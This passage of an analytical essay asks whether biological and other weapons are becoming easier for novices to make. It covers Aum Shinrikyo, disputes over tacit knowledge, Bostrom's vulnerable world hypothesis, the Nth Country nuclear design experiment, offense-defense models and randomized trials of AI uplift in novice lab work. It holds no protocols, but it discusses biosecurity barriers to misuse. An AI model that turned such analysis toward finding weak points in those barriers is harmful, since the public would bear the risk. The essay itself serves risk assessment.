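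The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a non-state group that tried to use biological weapons. Olvera reports that it had an estimated $1 billion and that its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It also had a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library. Its attempts between 1990 and 1995 nevertheless made no one ill. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who studied the cult, suggested that the difference between book knowledge and hands-on knowledge might help explain the failure.

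Marris and colleagues also cite a 1999 article by the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg. He complained that American officials kept saying such weapons were easy to make in kitchens and garages, although the government's classified assessments of the cult resembled his.

Aum had money and members with scientific degrees, and it still failed. That doesn't show that similar groups would nearly always fail, because a group with an even chance of success would fail half the time. The reader who disagreed with Olvera about pipetting called the cult's incompetence "freakish" and doubted that another group would repeat it.

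### Five assumptions about synthetic biology

Jefferson and colleagues brought many of these objections together in 2014. They identified five "myths" that they kept meeting in discussions of synthetic biology and security:

1. Synthetic biology is deskilling biology, which makes it easier for terrorists to exploit.
2. It has created a community of amateur biologists whose knowledge, tools and equipment could help terrorists.
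3. DNA synthesis has become cheaper and easy to outsource, which will help terrorists to make dangerous agents.
4. Synthetic biology could be used to design radically new pathogens.
5. Terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties.

They use "myth" to mean an assumption repeated so often that nobody asks for evidence, rather than a falsehood. They challenge the first myth by citing the struggles of iGEM teams and amateurs, and the trouble professionals still had with every stage of building with standard parts. They challenge the second by arguing that people overstate how sophisticated amateur work is and overlook the precautions amateurs take. BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, requires everyone to take safety training before working there, whatever their experience, and a committee reviews any request to use an organism that is not on an approved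 list.

The last two assumptions have less to do with skill. Jefferson and colleagues dispute the fourth on the grounds that the researchers in the two most cited experiments had not designed the results they got. They dispute the fifth by arguing that the three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people were all small, with few casualties.

The evidence for all this is qualitative. The three researchers drew on years of attending scientific and security meetings, a review of documents, and a one-day workshop with 23 specialists. They say they used the documents mostly to confirm and illustrate their conclusions from the meetings. This is a reasonable way to find out what people assume, and it shows that those people often had little evidence for saying biology was becoming easy. It can't show how much easier biology had become, because nobody gave beginners the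 same task at two dates and counted how many succeeded.

### Why cheap DNA does not measure skill

The third assumption confuses price with skill, which is an old confusion. Rob Carlson's graphs of the falling cost and rising productivity of DNA synthesis, now called "Carlson curves", first appeared in the 2003 article that predicted the inevitable spread of skills. A reader could easily mistake the graphs for a measurement of that spread.

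A customer can order DNA from a company without having the skill to make it. This deskilling applies to one task, making DNA, and it happened when companies began to accept orders, whatever they charged. Later price cuts don't change how much the customer needs to know to place an order or to do anything useful with the DNA.

The price of DNA can't be used to measure how much skill biology requires. By 2014 customers were paying about $0.30 per base pair, the unit in which biologists measure DNA, and Jefferson and colleagues report that the price had hardly changed since 2008. Biology could still have become easier during those six years, because teaching, kits and instruments could all have improved without affecting the price.

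Lower prices can help people succeed because they can afford more tries. Suppose a student's classroom experiment has a 20% chance of working, and each try uses $300 worth of DNA. If the price falls by 90%, the same $300 pays for ten tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works rises to 89%. The student is no more skilled at the start, and the experiment is no easier, but anyone who counted only successful students would see a big improvement and might attribute it to deskilling.

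### Claims that change with the audience

Marris and colleagues asked why synthetic biologists, who had reason to reassure the public, spoke so freely about their field's dangers. They concluded that the promise and the danger both depend on the claim that engineering can remove the need for craft skill. If it can, synthetic biology is revolutionary and deserves funding, but terrorists could use it too. A 2003 study for American government agencies, led by Drew Endy, one of the field's founders, described biological technology as a danger "on par with any past experience" and presented synthetic biology as a way to reduce that danger.

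At the 2014 workshop in London, synthetic biologists' claims about deskilling changed during the day. Social scientists described how the need for tacit knowledge had held back state weapons programmes. A synthetic biologist replied that many of these problems would go away "because this is engineering". Another said that future synthetic biologists would have none of the scars that molecular biology had left on earlier researchers. This alarmed the security specialists, and some synthetic biologists then said that deskilling had never meant that anyone could do the work. Marris and colleagues think this change was unconscious, but acknowledge that some of it reflected real differences of opinion between British and American researchers.

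Security organisations have reason to prefer the alarming account because their job is to prepare for threats. A senior health official at the US Department of Homeland Security joked that he and his colleagues were "paid to be paranoid". Citation counts also favour the alarming account. Tucker's 2006 article on synthetic biology, written with a colleague, did not mention tacit knowledge and drew about 12 citations a year up to 2014, while his 2011 article, which discussed it at length, drew fewer than two.

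In 2011 the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning these weapons, wrote that kits were helping less skilled people do work that had once taken significant training. In 2014, however, it reported a growing need for tacit knowledge in the life sciences. Marris and colleagues criticise both statements for misunderstanding tacit knowledge. But both could be true if established techniques were getting easier while new research relied on more complicated equipment and larger teams.

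The sceptics also have an interest in the outcome. Marris and colleagues work in the social study of science, where the importance of tacit knowledge is a central finding. Neither side's interest is evidence against its claims. The observations by Marris and colleagues do show that a scientist's statement about deskilling is weak evidence unless the scientist says which task has become easier, and for whom.

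On the day the workshop report came out, Endy asked on Twitter what fraction of iGEM teams could reconstruct a viral pathogen if the competition's rules were different, adding that nobody should change them. Marris, relying on studies of a few teams, answered zero because the students were unlikely to have the tacit knowledge. Endy called this wishful thinking and pointed to more reliable parts and a tenfold fall in costs. Neither had data on how often students succeeded at any comparable task.

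### Amateurs who altered plants

Predictions that amateurs would soon engineer living things are older than synthetic biology. In 2007 the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined kits that would let gardeners engineer new roses and orchids, and games in which children would compete to grow the prickliest cactus. In reply, Tucker cited Helen Anne Curry's research on plant breeding and concluded from it that earlier methods promised to amateurs had never reached them.

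Curry's published work contradicts that conclusion. *From garden biotech to garage biotech* (Curry, 2013) describes amateurs who used radiation and chemicals on plants, and compares them with today's amateur biologists. *A Historian's Guide to Amateur Plant Breeding* (2016), SCI's report of a lecture by Curry, describes adventurous gardeners who went to universities and hospitals in the 1920s and 1930s to get access to X-rays. They had very few successes, but professional breeders did little better with the same method, so lack of skill can't be the main reason the amateurs failed.

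Colchicine worked better. Plant scientists showed in 1937 that this chemical could double a plant's chromosomes, which sometimes produced larger flowers or fruit. It was already widely available as a gout treatment, so amateurs didn't have to wait for anyone to simplify the method, and they took it up very quickly. Almost from the start, trying the method took much less skill than discovering it.

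After the Second World War, some gardeners bought seeds that a supplier had already irradiated, so they only needed to know how to grow plants. They compared their results through a British club called the Atomic Gardening Society. In a CRASSH interview about Curry's book *Evolution Made to Order*, Curry describes a 1960s fad for "Atomic Energized" seeds.

The history supports a more limited claim than Tucker's. Amateurs often get hold of new biological methods, sometimes within a few years, but wide use doesn't mean that they get the results promoters promised. Their enthusiasm is not evidence of how many succeeded either, because magazines and clubs had more reason to publicise giant flowers than dead seedlings.

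### How long laboratory skills take to learn

In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the sceptics had made the useful concept of tacit knowledge too broad. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In their view, people use the term for everything from holding a pipette correctly to an expert's judgement about an experiment that has failed for no obvious reason. The paper ranks these skills by how long they take to learn.

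| Laboratory skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but they object that when analysts group all these skills together, the skills that are quick to learn seem as hard as the slow ones. They say that the quicker skills have plenty of published training material, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They also point out that many people have learned these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, iGEM has about 7,500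 competitors a year, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

The numbers of graduates and competitors are weak evidence that the skills are easy to learn. Nearly all of these people had teachers, equipment and a reason to persist, and many people also learn hard skills such as playing the violin. The learning times are judgements too, though some of the sceptics' own evidence supports them. The Manchester amateurs, whom Jefferson and colleagues cite to show how hard laboratory work is, reported learning to pipette in weeks. The iGEM student who gave up had only a short project in which to learn. Both cases show that the skills take time, but perhaps a few months rather than many years.

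SecureBio's argument also depends on which skills misuse would require. Jia and colleagues contend that some expert judgement, though hard to acquire, is unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. If they are right, the years it takes to become an expert are the wrong measure of the barrier to misuse. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a public proof would be a guide to misuse.

### The sceptics' reply

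The best available answer to SecureBio's article is in an earlier one by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who warns against treating tacit knowledge as a set of techniques or tips that one person can pick up. A table of individual skills or a count of biology graduates leaves out what teams and organisations know. Someone might learn every skill in the table and still be unable to combine them in a long project, especially in secret and without colleagues.

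The article also challenges SecureBio's distinction between following a protocol and adapting one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that every protocol needs some adaptation in a new place, because equipment, materials and even the water differ. If so, a novice needs the skill of adapting protocols, which takes months to years to learn, as well as the skills that take weeks. Jia and colleagues can reply that a protocol which tolerates errors will also tolerate small differences between laboratories. School experiments suggest that this is true of some protocols, though schools often use pretested kits. The Soviet plant's experience shows that it isn't true of all protocols.

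Beginners in a field also can't tell whether the instructions they receive are right. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this point to AI models, whose protocols can contain serious errors. But a beginner who gets wrong advice may still notice that the experiment has failed and ask again, so errors matter most when the failure is hard to see. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, thinks that AI could become a concern for weapons development but that the possibility remains distant.

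Automation could eventually make some of this dispute obsolete. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to replace much of the know-how that people now learn by practice. Current systems are built for particular projects, and experts must recalibrate them for each new kind of work. Until that changes, automation mostly shifts the skill from the person at the bench to the person who sets up the machine, much as a booter's customers depend on its operators.

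The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mainly from large programmes that tried to turn research into weapons, which needed many specialists for years. Jia and colleagues consider one person learning to carry out laboratory procedures. A smaller project may need less skill than a state programme did, but working alone may be harder than results from a teaching laboratory suggest. Researchers can test part of this by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks and counting how many finish them. Testing how a group would perform over several years in hiding is much harder, so evidence on that will probably still come from a few old and unusual cases.

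## Does easier misuse lead to more harm?

SecureBio and the sceptics disagree about how much skill dangerous biology takes, but both treat the answer as important for public safety. Behind this lies an assumption that harm rises as misuse gets easier. The argument for it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The skill needed to cause a given harm falls over time.
2. More people therefore become able to cause it.
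3. Some of these people want to.
4. Some of those who want to will try.
5. Defences do not improve enough to make up for the extra attempts.
6. Harm therefore rises.

The quantities involved multiply. Suppose K people are able to cause a certain harm, a share w of them want to, and a share r of those try in a given year. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and does an amount of damage h, the expected damage per year is

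H = K × w × r × s × h

Deskilling raises K, the number of people able to misuse a technology, but H, the expected damage, rises only if the other terms don't fall enough to cancel the increase. If ten times as many people become able to misuse it, while the share who try and the success rate both fall by two-thirds, expected damage rises by only 11%.

### Easy nukes and mad science

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which they needed only glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

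In that world Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal. Even in what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed, some by extortionists and some by people curious to see what would happen.

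Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be a "Type-1 vulnerability", a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few people would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom calls people who would do this even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. States could avoid it only by becoming far better at policing individuals or at governing the world together.

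In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described a similar idea, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every eighteen months. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles every couple of years. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power reduces the understanding a person needs to build an AI but does not make it any easier to build a safe one.

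People now apply the maxim to weapons in general, where it is a slogan rather than a finding. Taken literally, it means the minimum IQ needed falls by 15 points, or one standard deviation, every 22.5 years, but nobody has measured the starting minimum or how fast it changes. IQ is also a poor measure of the skill required, much of which comes from practice. Yudkowsky himself later used a calculation of the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth as an example of nonsense that careful statistics cannot fix.

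Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The thought experiment makes it believable that harm would follow if mass destruction became easy, but it is not evidence for the first premise, that mass destruction is becoming easy.

### Nuclear weapons and the first premise

Real nuclear weapons are a counterexample. When Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after the first bombs, only nine states had them, and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one.

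In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much of this difficulty lay in the design by asking two young physicists, later joined by a third, to design a credible weapon from public sources alone. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists had to avoid all classified information and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not reveal anything. The managers expected the "Nth Country Experiment" to last a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of work.

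James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's reports, later told officials that it had succeeded. A State Department notice called the design "workable". If so, three physicists working part-time had repeated on paper what some of the world's best scientists did at Los Alamos. Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty more years of published science to read.

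In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that anyone should cite the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. Censors removed most of the report, including the parts that would settle whether the design worked. In what remains, reviewers at the laboratory say their calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the predicted size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. The only favourable verdict Wellerstein found was one participant's recollection, decades later, that Frank had said the result would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

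The documents published in 2025 weaken this objection because they show that Frank, who was qualified to judge, called the experiment a success at the time. But outsiders still can't check what he meant by success. Wellerstein's doubt about confidence also remains, since American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had exploded thousands of them, and the three physicists never tested theirs.

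Even a complete success would have covered only design, which is one step in making a bomb. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use Livermore's computers and assume that their imaginary country had factories to build their design. The plant to produce the bomb material would have cost about $60 million at the time and needed several hundred people to run it. According to Dennis, a country also needs money, chemists, engineers and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Reducing the skill needed for design therefore does very little to help someone who cannot complete the other steps.

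Know-how can also disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of the spread of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that much of what designers know is tacit. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, that knowledge would die with its holders. The weapons would then have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something like reinvent them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) draws on the same research tradition to examine what, beyond treaties and inspections, could make disarmament hard to reverse in practice.

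The Livermore result mostly shows why the qualification matters, although it seems to contradict this. The three physicists reinvented something much faster than it was first invented because they knew it was possible. Losing the know-how would probably delay a capable state by years without stopping it. Frank agreed with MacKenzie and Spinardi about the limits of written documents. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

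The first premise is therefore well supported for some technologies but false as a general law. The required skill fell for PCR, for setting off a powerful explosive and for knocking a website offline, and each time someone sold a product or service that did the hard part. No company sells atomic bombs or the material for them, and governments work hard to prevent such sales. We have much less reason to expect the hardest step to get easier when it has no legitimate customers.

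The second premise nearly follows from the first, though how many more people meet a lower requirement depends on how ability is distributed, as the bell-curve example showed. The premise fails if the main obstacle is obtaining a material, because K then stays the same however simple the other steps become.

### Whether the people with the skill want to use it

Bostrom supports the third premise by arguing that a large enough group of able people will include some who want to commit mass destruction, since any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. The argument works best if skill and the wish to harm are independent. The United States has over 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be about 300 such people in the whole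 population but only 0.2 among the biologists. Probably no one would then use a weapon that required a doctorate, whereas hundreds would use one that required no training.

The assumption that the ability to do harm and the wish to do it are independent is doubtful, and the correlation could be positive or negative. People who complete a long training have shown patience, have colleagues who might notice something odd, and have a career to lose. If they are less inclined to violence than everyone else, deskilling is more dangerous than the example implies, because it gives the ability to people who are more likely to want to do harm.

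On the other hand, someone who badly wants to cause harm can learn the necessary skills or recruit people who have them, as Aum Shinrikyo did. American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior government biodefence researcher, although few people are likely to have both that much skill and the desire to cause harm. If determined attackers can get the skill anyway, lowering the skill requirement mostly adds people who would not have made the effort. There may be many of them, but they are probably easier to deter.

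Nobody knows how many people want destruction on Bostrom's scale. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, points out that even villains need a world in which to enjoy their profits or power, and expects that those who destroyed it would be quite surprised to have done so. This makes deliberate destruction look less likely, but it also suggests a route to disaster that doesn't depend on the third premise. People can cause accidents without wanting to, and the more people can use a technology, the more can mishandle it.

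The record of ordinary violence and crime clearly shows that some capable people want to do harm. The evidence that anyone wants to do harm on the largest scale comes from only a few groups. Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. That seems right, but a group may want a weapon that kills thousands of its enemies without wanting one that would also kill its own members.

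### Attackers who already have something simpler

Most people who want to hurt others can already do so with a knife or a car, and many attackers in Europe have used these. Cronin's history of violent groups shows a similar pattern. An attacker with a simple method that works has little reason to learn a complicated one, so the complicated method could become much easier and still go unused.

This explains well why new technologies appear so rarely in attacks, but it is less reassuring about the future than it seems. Attackers who prefer simple methods avoid a method while it is difficult, then adopt it faster once deskilling has made it simple. Booters, for example, attracted many customers who could not have built an attack system themselves.

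The effect of switching methods depends on how the new method differs from the old one. If 100 attackers a year each kill two people on average, they cause 200 deaths. That total stays the same if ten of them switch to a newly easy method that is equally deadly, but it rises to 380 if each of the ten kills 20 people with the new method. All the extra harm in this case comes from h, the damage per success, since the number of attackers is unchanged. New methods can also add harm by reaching protected targets or making arrest less likely.

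The share of capable people who try to misuse a technology can stay low for years and then jump, as it seems to have done with dynamite. Bostrom expects the same would happen with easy nukes, because a first attack would give others the idea. A decade with little misuse after a technology becomes easy to use is therefore weak evidence that people won't misuse it later. History supports the fourth premise, but we can't use it to predict when attempts will come or how many there will be.

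### Whether defences keep up

Yudkowsky (2008) argues that attacking generally takes less sophisticated technology than defending. His examples are that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, that armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and that no shield yet stops a nuclear explosion. But these are selected examples, and invention dates are weak evidence of how well people are protected now. The smallpox vaccine, for example, came late but helped eradicate the disease.

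A more careful treatment is Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, and find that the answer can change along the way. One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let the attacker find A of them and the defender D, each at random. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows is then, on average,

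A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives the following results.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, so nearly all of the attacker's discoveries are useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for armies. A small defending force leaves gaps along a border where an invader can concentrate its troops, but a large enough force covers the whole border. They mention the Maginot Line, which France left unfinished along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost.

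Among other simplifications, the software model assumes that no new flaws appear and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, though in practice owners are often slow to patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax some of their assumptions and still find the same pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar tools, the defender does even better. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching for flaws could help either side in the short run, and that it would decisively favour defenders if they could find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They don't expect every kind of conflict to follow this pattern, and think missile defence probably doesn't.

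Deskilling can make the same work easier for both attackers and defenders, but it also increases the number of attackers. If the defender has fixed 80 of 100 flaws, a beginner whose tool finds one of the 100 at random has a 20% chance of finding one that still works. If ten beginners search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. That chance falls to about 10% if the defender has fixed 99 flaws. A defence that would usually stop one attacker therefore offers little protection against many, and fixing the last few flaws matters most.

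Defenders gain as much as attackers from deskilling when both need to do the same thing and the defender's work protects many people at once. Looking for software flaws can meet both conditions, since the maker of a program can find a flaw once and send the repair to everybody. Explosives meet neither condition, since a simpler way to make a bomb doesn't help the police, who have relied on measures such as restricting dynamite and watching for people who try to buy it. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling everyone a machine to make it. Legitimate customers would still avoid the skilled work, and someone would see what they ordered.

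The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five as a general claim. Some defences have caught up and others have not, depending on the technology and on what governments and companies choose to do. The premise is more plausible over short periods, because people usually have to see an attack before they can develop a defence against it.

### Many small harms and one very large one

How much protection is enough depends on how much harm an attack could do. Bostrom compares two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of modest power. The danger from a group like Aum would grow considerably, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a disease that kills billions after a single release. Protection would have to stop every attempt, and Bostrom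 thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Suppose 200 groups a year attempt something, and each has a 1% chance of success.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.01 | 1% |

If each success kills ten people, a defence that halves the success rate halves the deaths. But if a single success is a catastrophe, the same defence only reduces the chance of catastrophe that year from 87% to 63%. To get it down to 1%, the defence has to stop all but one attempt in 20,000. People can also learn from small harms and correct for them, which they can't do if the first harm is final. Governments restricted dynamite after they had seen what bombers did with it, and software companies repair flaws after somebody exploits them.

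One objection is that 200 groups a year is unrealistically high. With two attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 2%, and halving the success rate nearly halves that chance. Bostrom names only two groups that sought such weapons, and Aum had far more money and expertise than the team of five in his scenario. Its failure suggests that making a biological weapon was not even "moderately easy" in the 1990s. Bostrom would presumably reply that his scenario describes a technology nobody has invented yet. That is fair, but the case for very large harms then rests on a conjecture about future inventions.

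Nobody has yet invented what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than to care or wisdom. The clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if one powerful invention in a hundred were fatal, there would still be a 37% chance of making a hundred of them without disaster. But the record would also be clean if there were no black balls to find, so it can't show that people have been lucky.

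The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking and so on, though many people in technology say they are. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases make a bad basis for policy.

It is reasonable to demand data on harms that are small and frequent. Deaths from bombings and losses from online fraud can be counted, and if deskilling were driving them up, the increase should eventually appear, although it would be hard to separate from the effects of changes in politics, policing and the number of people online. The same demand is unreasonable for catastrophes, because the yearly count would be zero until the first one happened. People who warn of catastrophes therefore have to rely on reasoning alone, and the weakest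 parts of that reasoning are whether a weapon capable of causing one can become easy to make and whether anyone would use it.

Harm can also grow when a technology gets no easier to misuse. Nuclear weapons never became easy to make, yet by 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 warheads, enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom puts such dangers in a separate category because they come from the incentives of powerful states.

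## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

Since 2025, researchers have given novices harmless laboratory tasks and counted how many finish them, mainly to find out whether AI models help. They usually assign the novices at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

A single trial measures how much AI helps one kind of person with one task at one date, so it can't show how the skill needed for that task changes over time. Measuring that change requires repeating the same task with later models.

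### Studies that graded written work

The first studies involved no laboratory work. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation had 36 people with varying expertise plan a biological attack on paper. Those with AI did about as well as those with the internet alone. That year OpenAI also gave written biology tasks to 50 people with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points among those with doctorates and 0.25 among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

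Later studies of written work found larger effects. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are successes divided by failures, not the share who succeed. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, and a 50% success rate to 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

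Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that the people who wrote it could carry it out. The institute tried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check its grading, but this shows only that the instructions could work. Transformer adds that the institute's internal studies found novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. Without a success rate for a comparison group, that doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

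The best-known result comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and *in silico* means on a computer. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a large gain, though the average novice was still wrong more than four times out of five. Accuracy with AI was therefore roughly three and a half times as high, not 4.16 times as people often say, because the 4.16 figure is also a ratio of odds.

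Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI. More surprisingly, the AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI averaged 25%, experts 33% and the models alone 49%.

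AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. All the novices had received the key scientific paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's usual help comes from finding the right source. That is plausible, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

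Written answers don't show how well people can do laboratory work with their hands. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial meant to test this. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

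On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had done so. A chemical test confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

These results are compatible with a large effect or none. If the AI had made no difference and four of the ten volunteers would have succeeded on the first try regardless, random assignment would still have put at least three of those four in the AI group 26% of the time. An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than they would have been for people working alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to distinguish the two groups well.

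They did see AI help go wrong. An earlier version of the model, which could process images and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should focus on such observations, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for tests of statistical significance to make sense. Observation is a good way to find out why AI helps or misleads people. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and only a larger trial can show whether AI changes how many succeed.

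### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial of AI help for novices in biology from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. 81% were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so they weren't a cross-section of the public.

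The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial kept them separate and used low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post questions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample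 came from.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome, specified in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without. Some summaries wrongly say that nobody finished. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

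The skill required depends heavily on the task. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, these novices already had enough skill for cell culture with the internet alone, given eight weeks and a good laboratory. They fell far short of that rate on the three core tasks together, with or without AI. If the threshold is 5%, both groups had enough skill for all three.

The same few people tended to succeed at everything. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who completed both virus production and cloning had finished the core set. Five people in one group and four in the other did so, compared with about two in each if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. The overlap is partly due to Hong and colleagues counting people who dropped out as failing everything they had not finished, but differences in ability probably account for some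 of it. Most people therefore had almost no chance of success and a few had a fairly good one, which an average success rate does not show.

### Signs of a modest benefit

The groups differed most clearly in cell culture, with a P value of 0.059. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

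This is reasonable evidence that AI helped with one task, but it is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 19% of the time. Excluding people with poor attendance can also bias the comparison, because AI access may have affected who kept coming.

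After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply novices' success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, they estimated the multiplier at 1.32.

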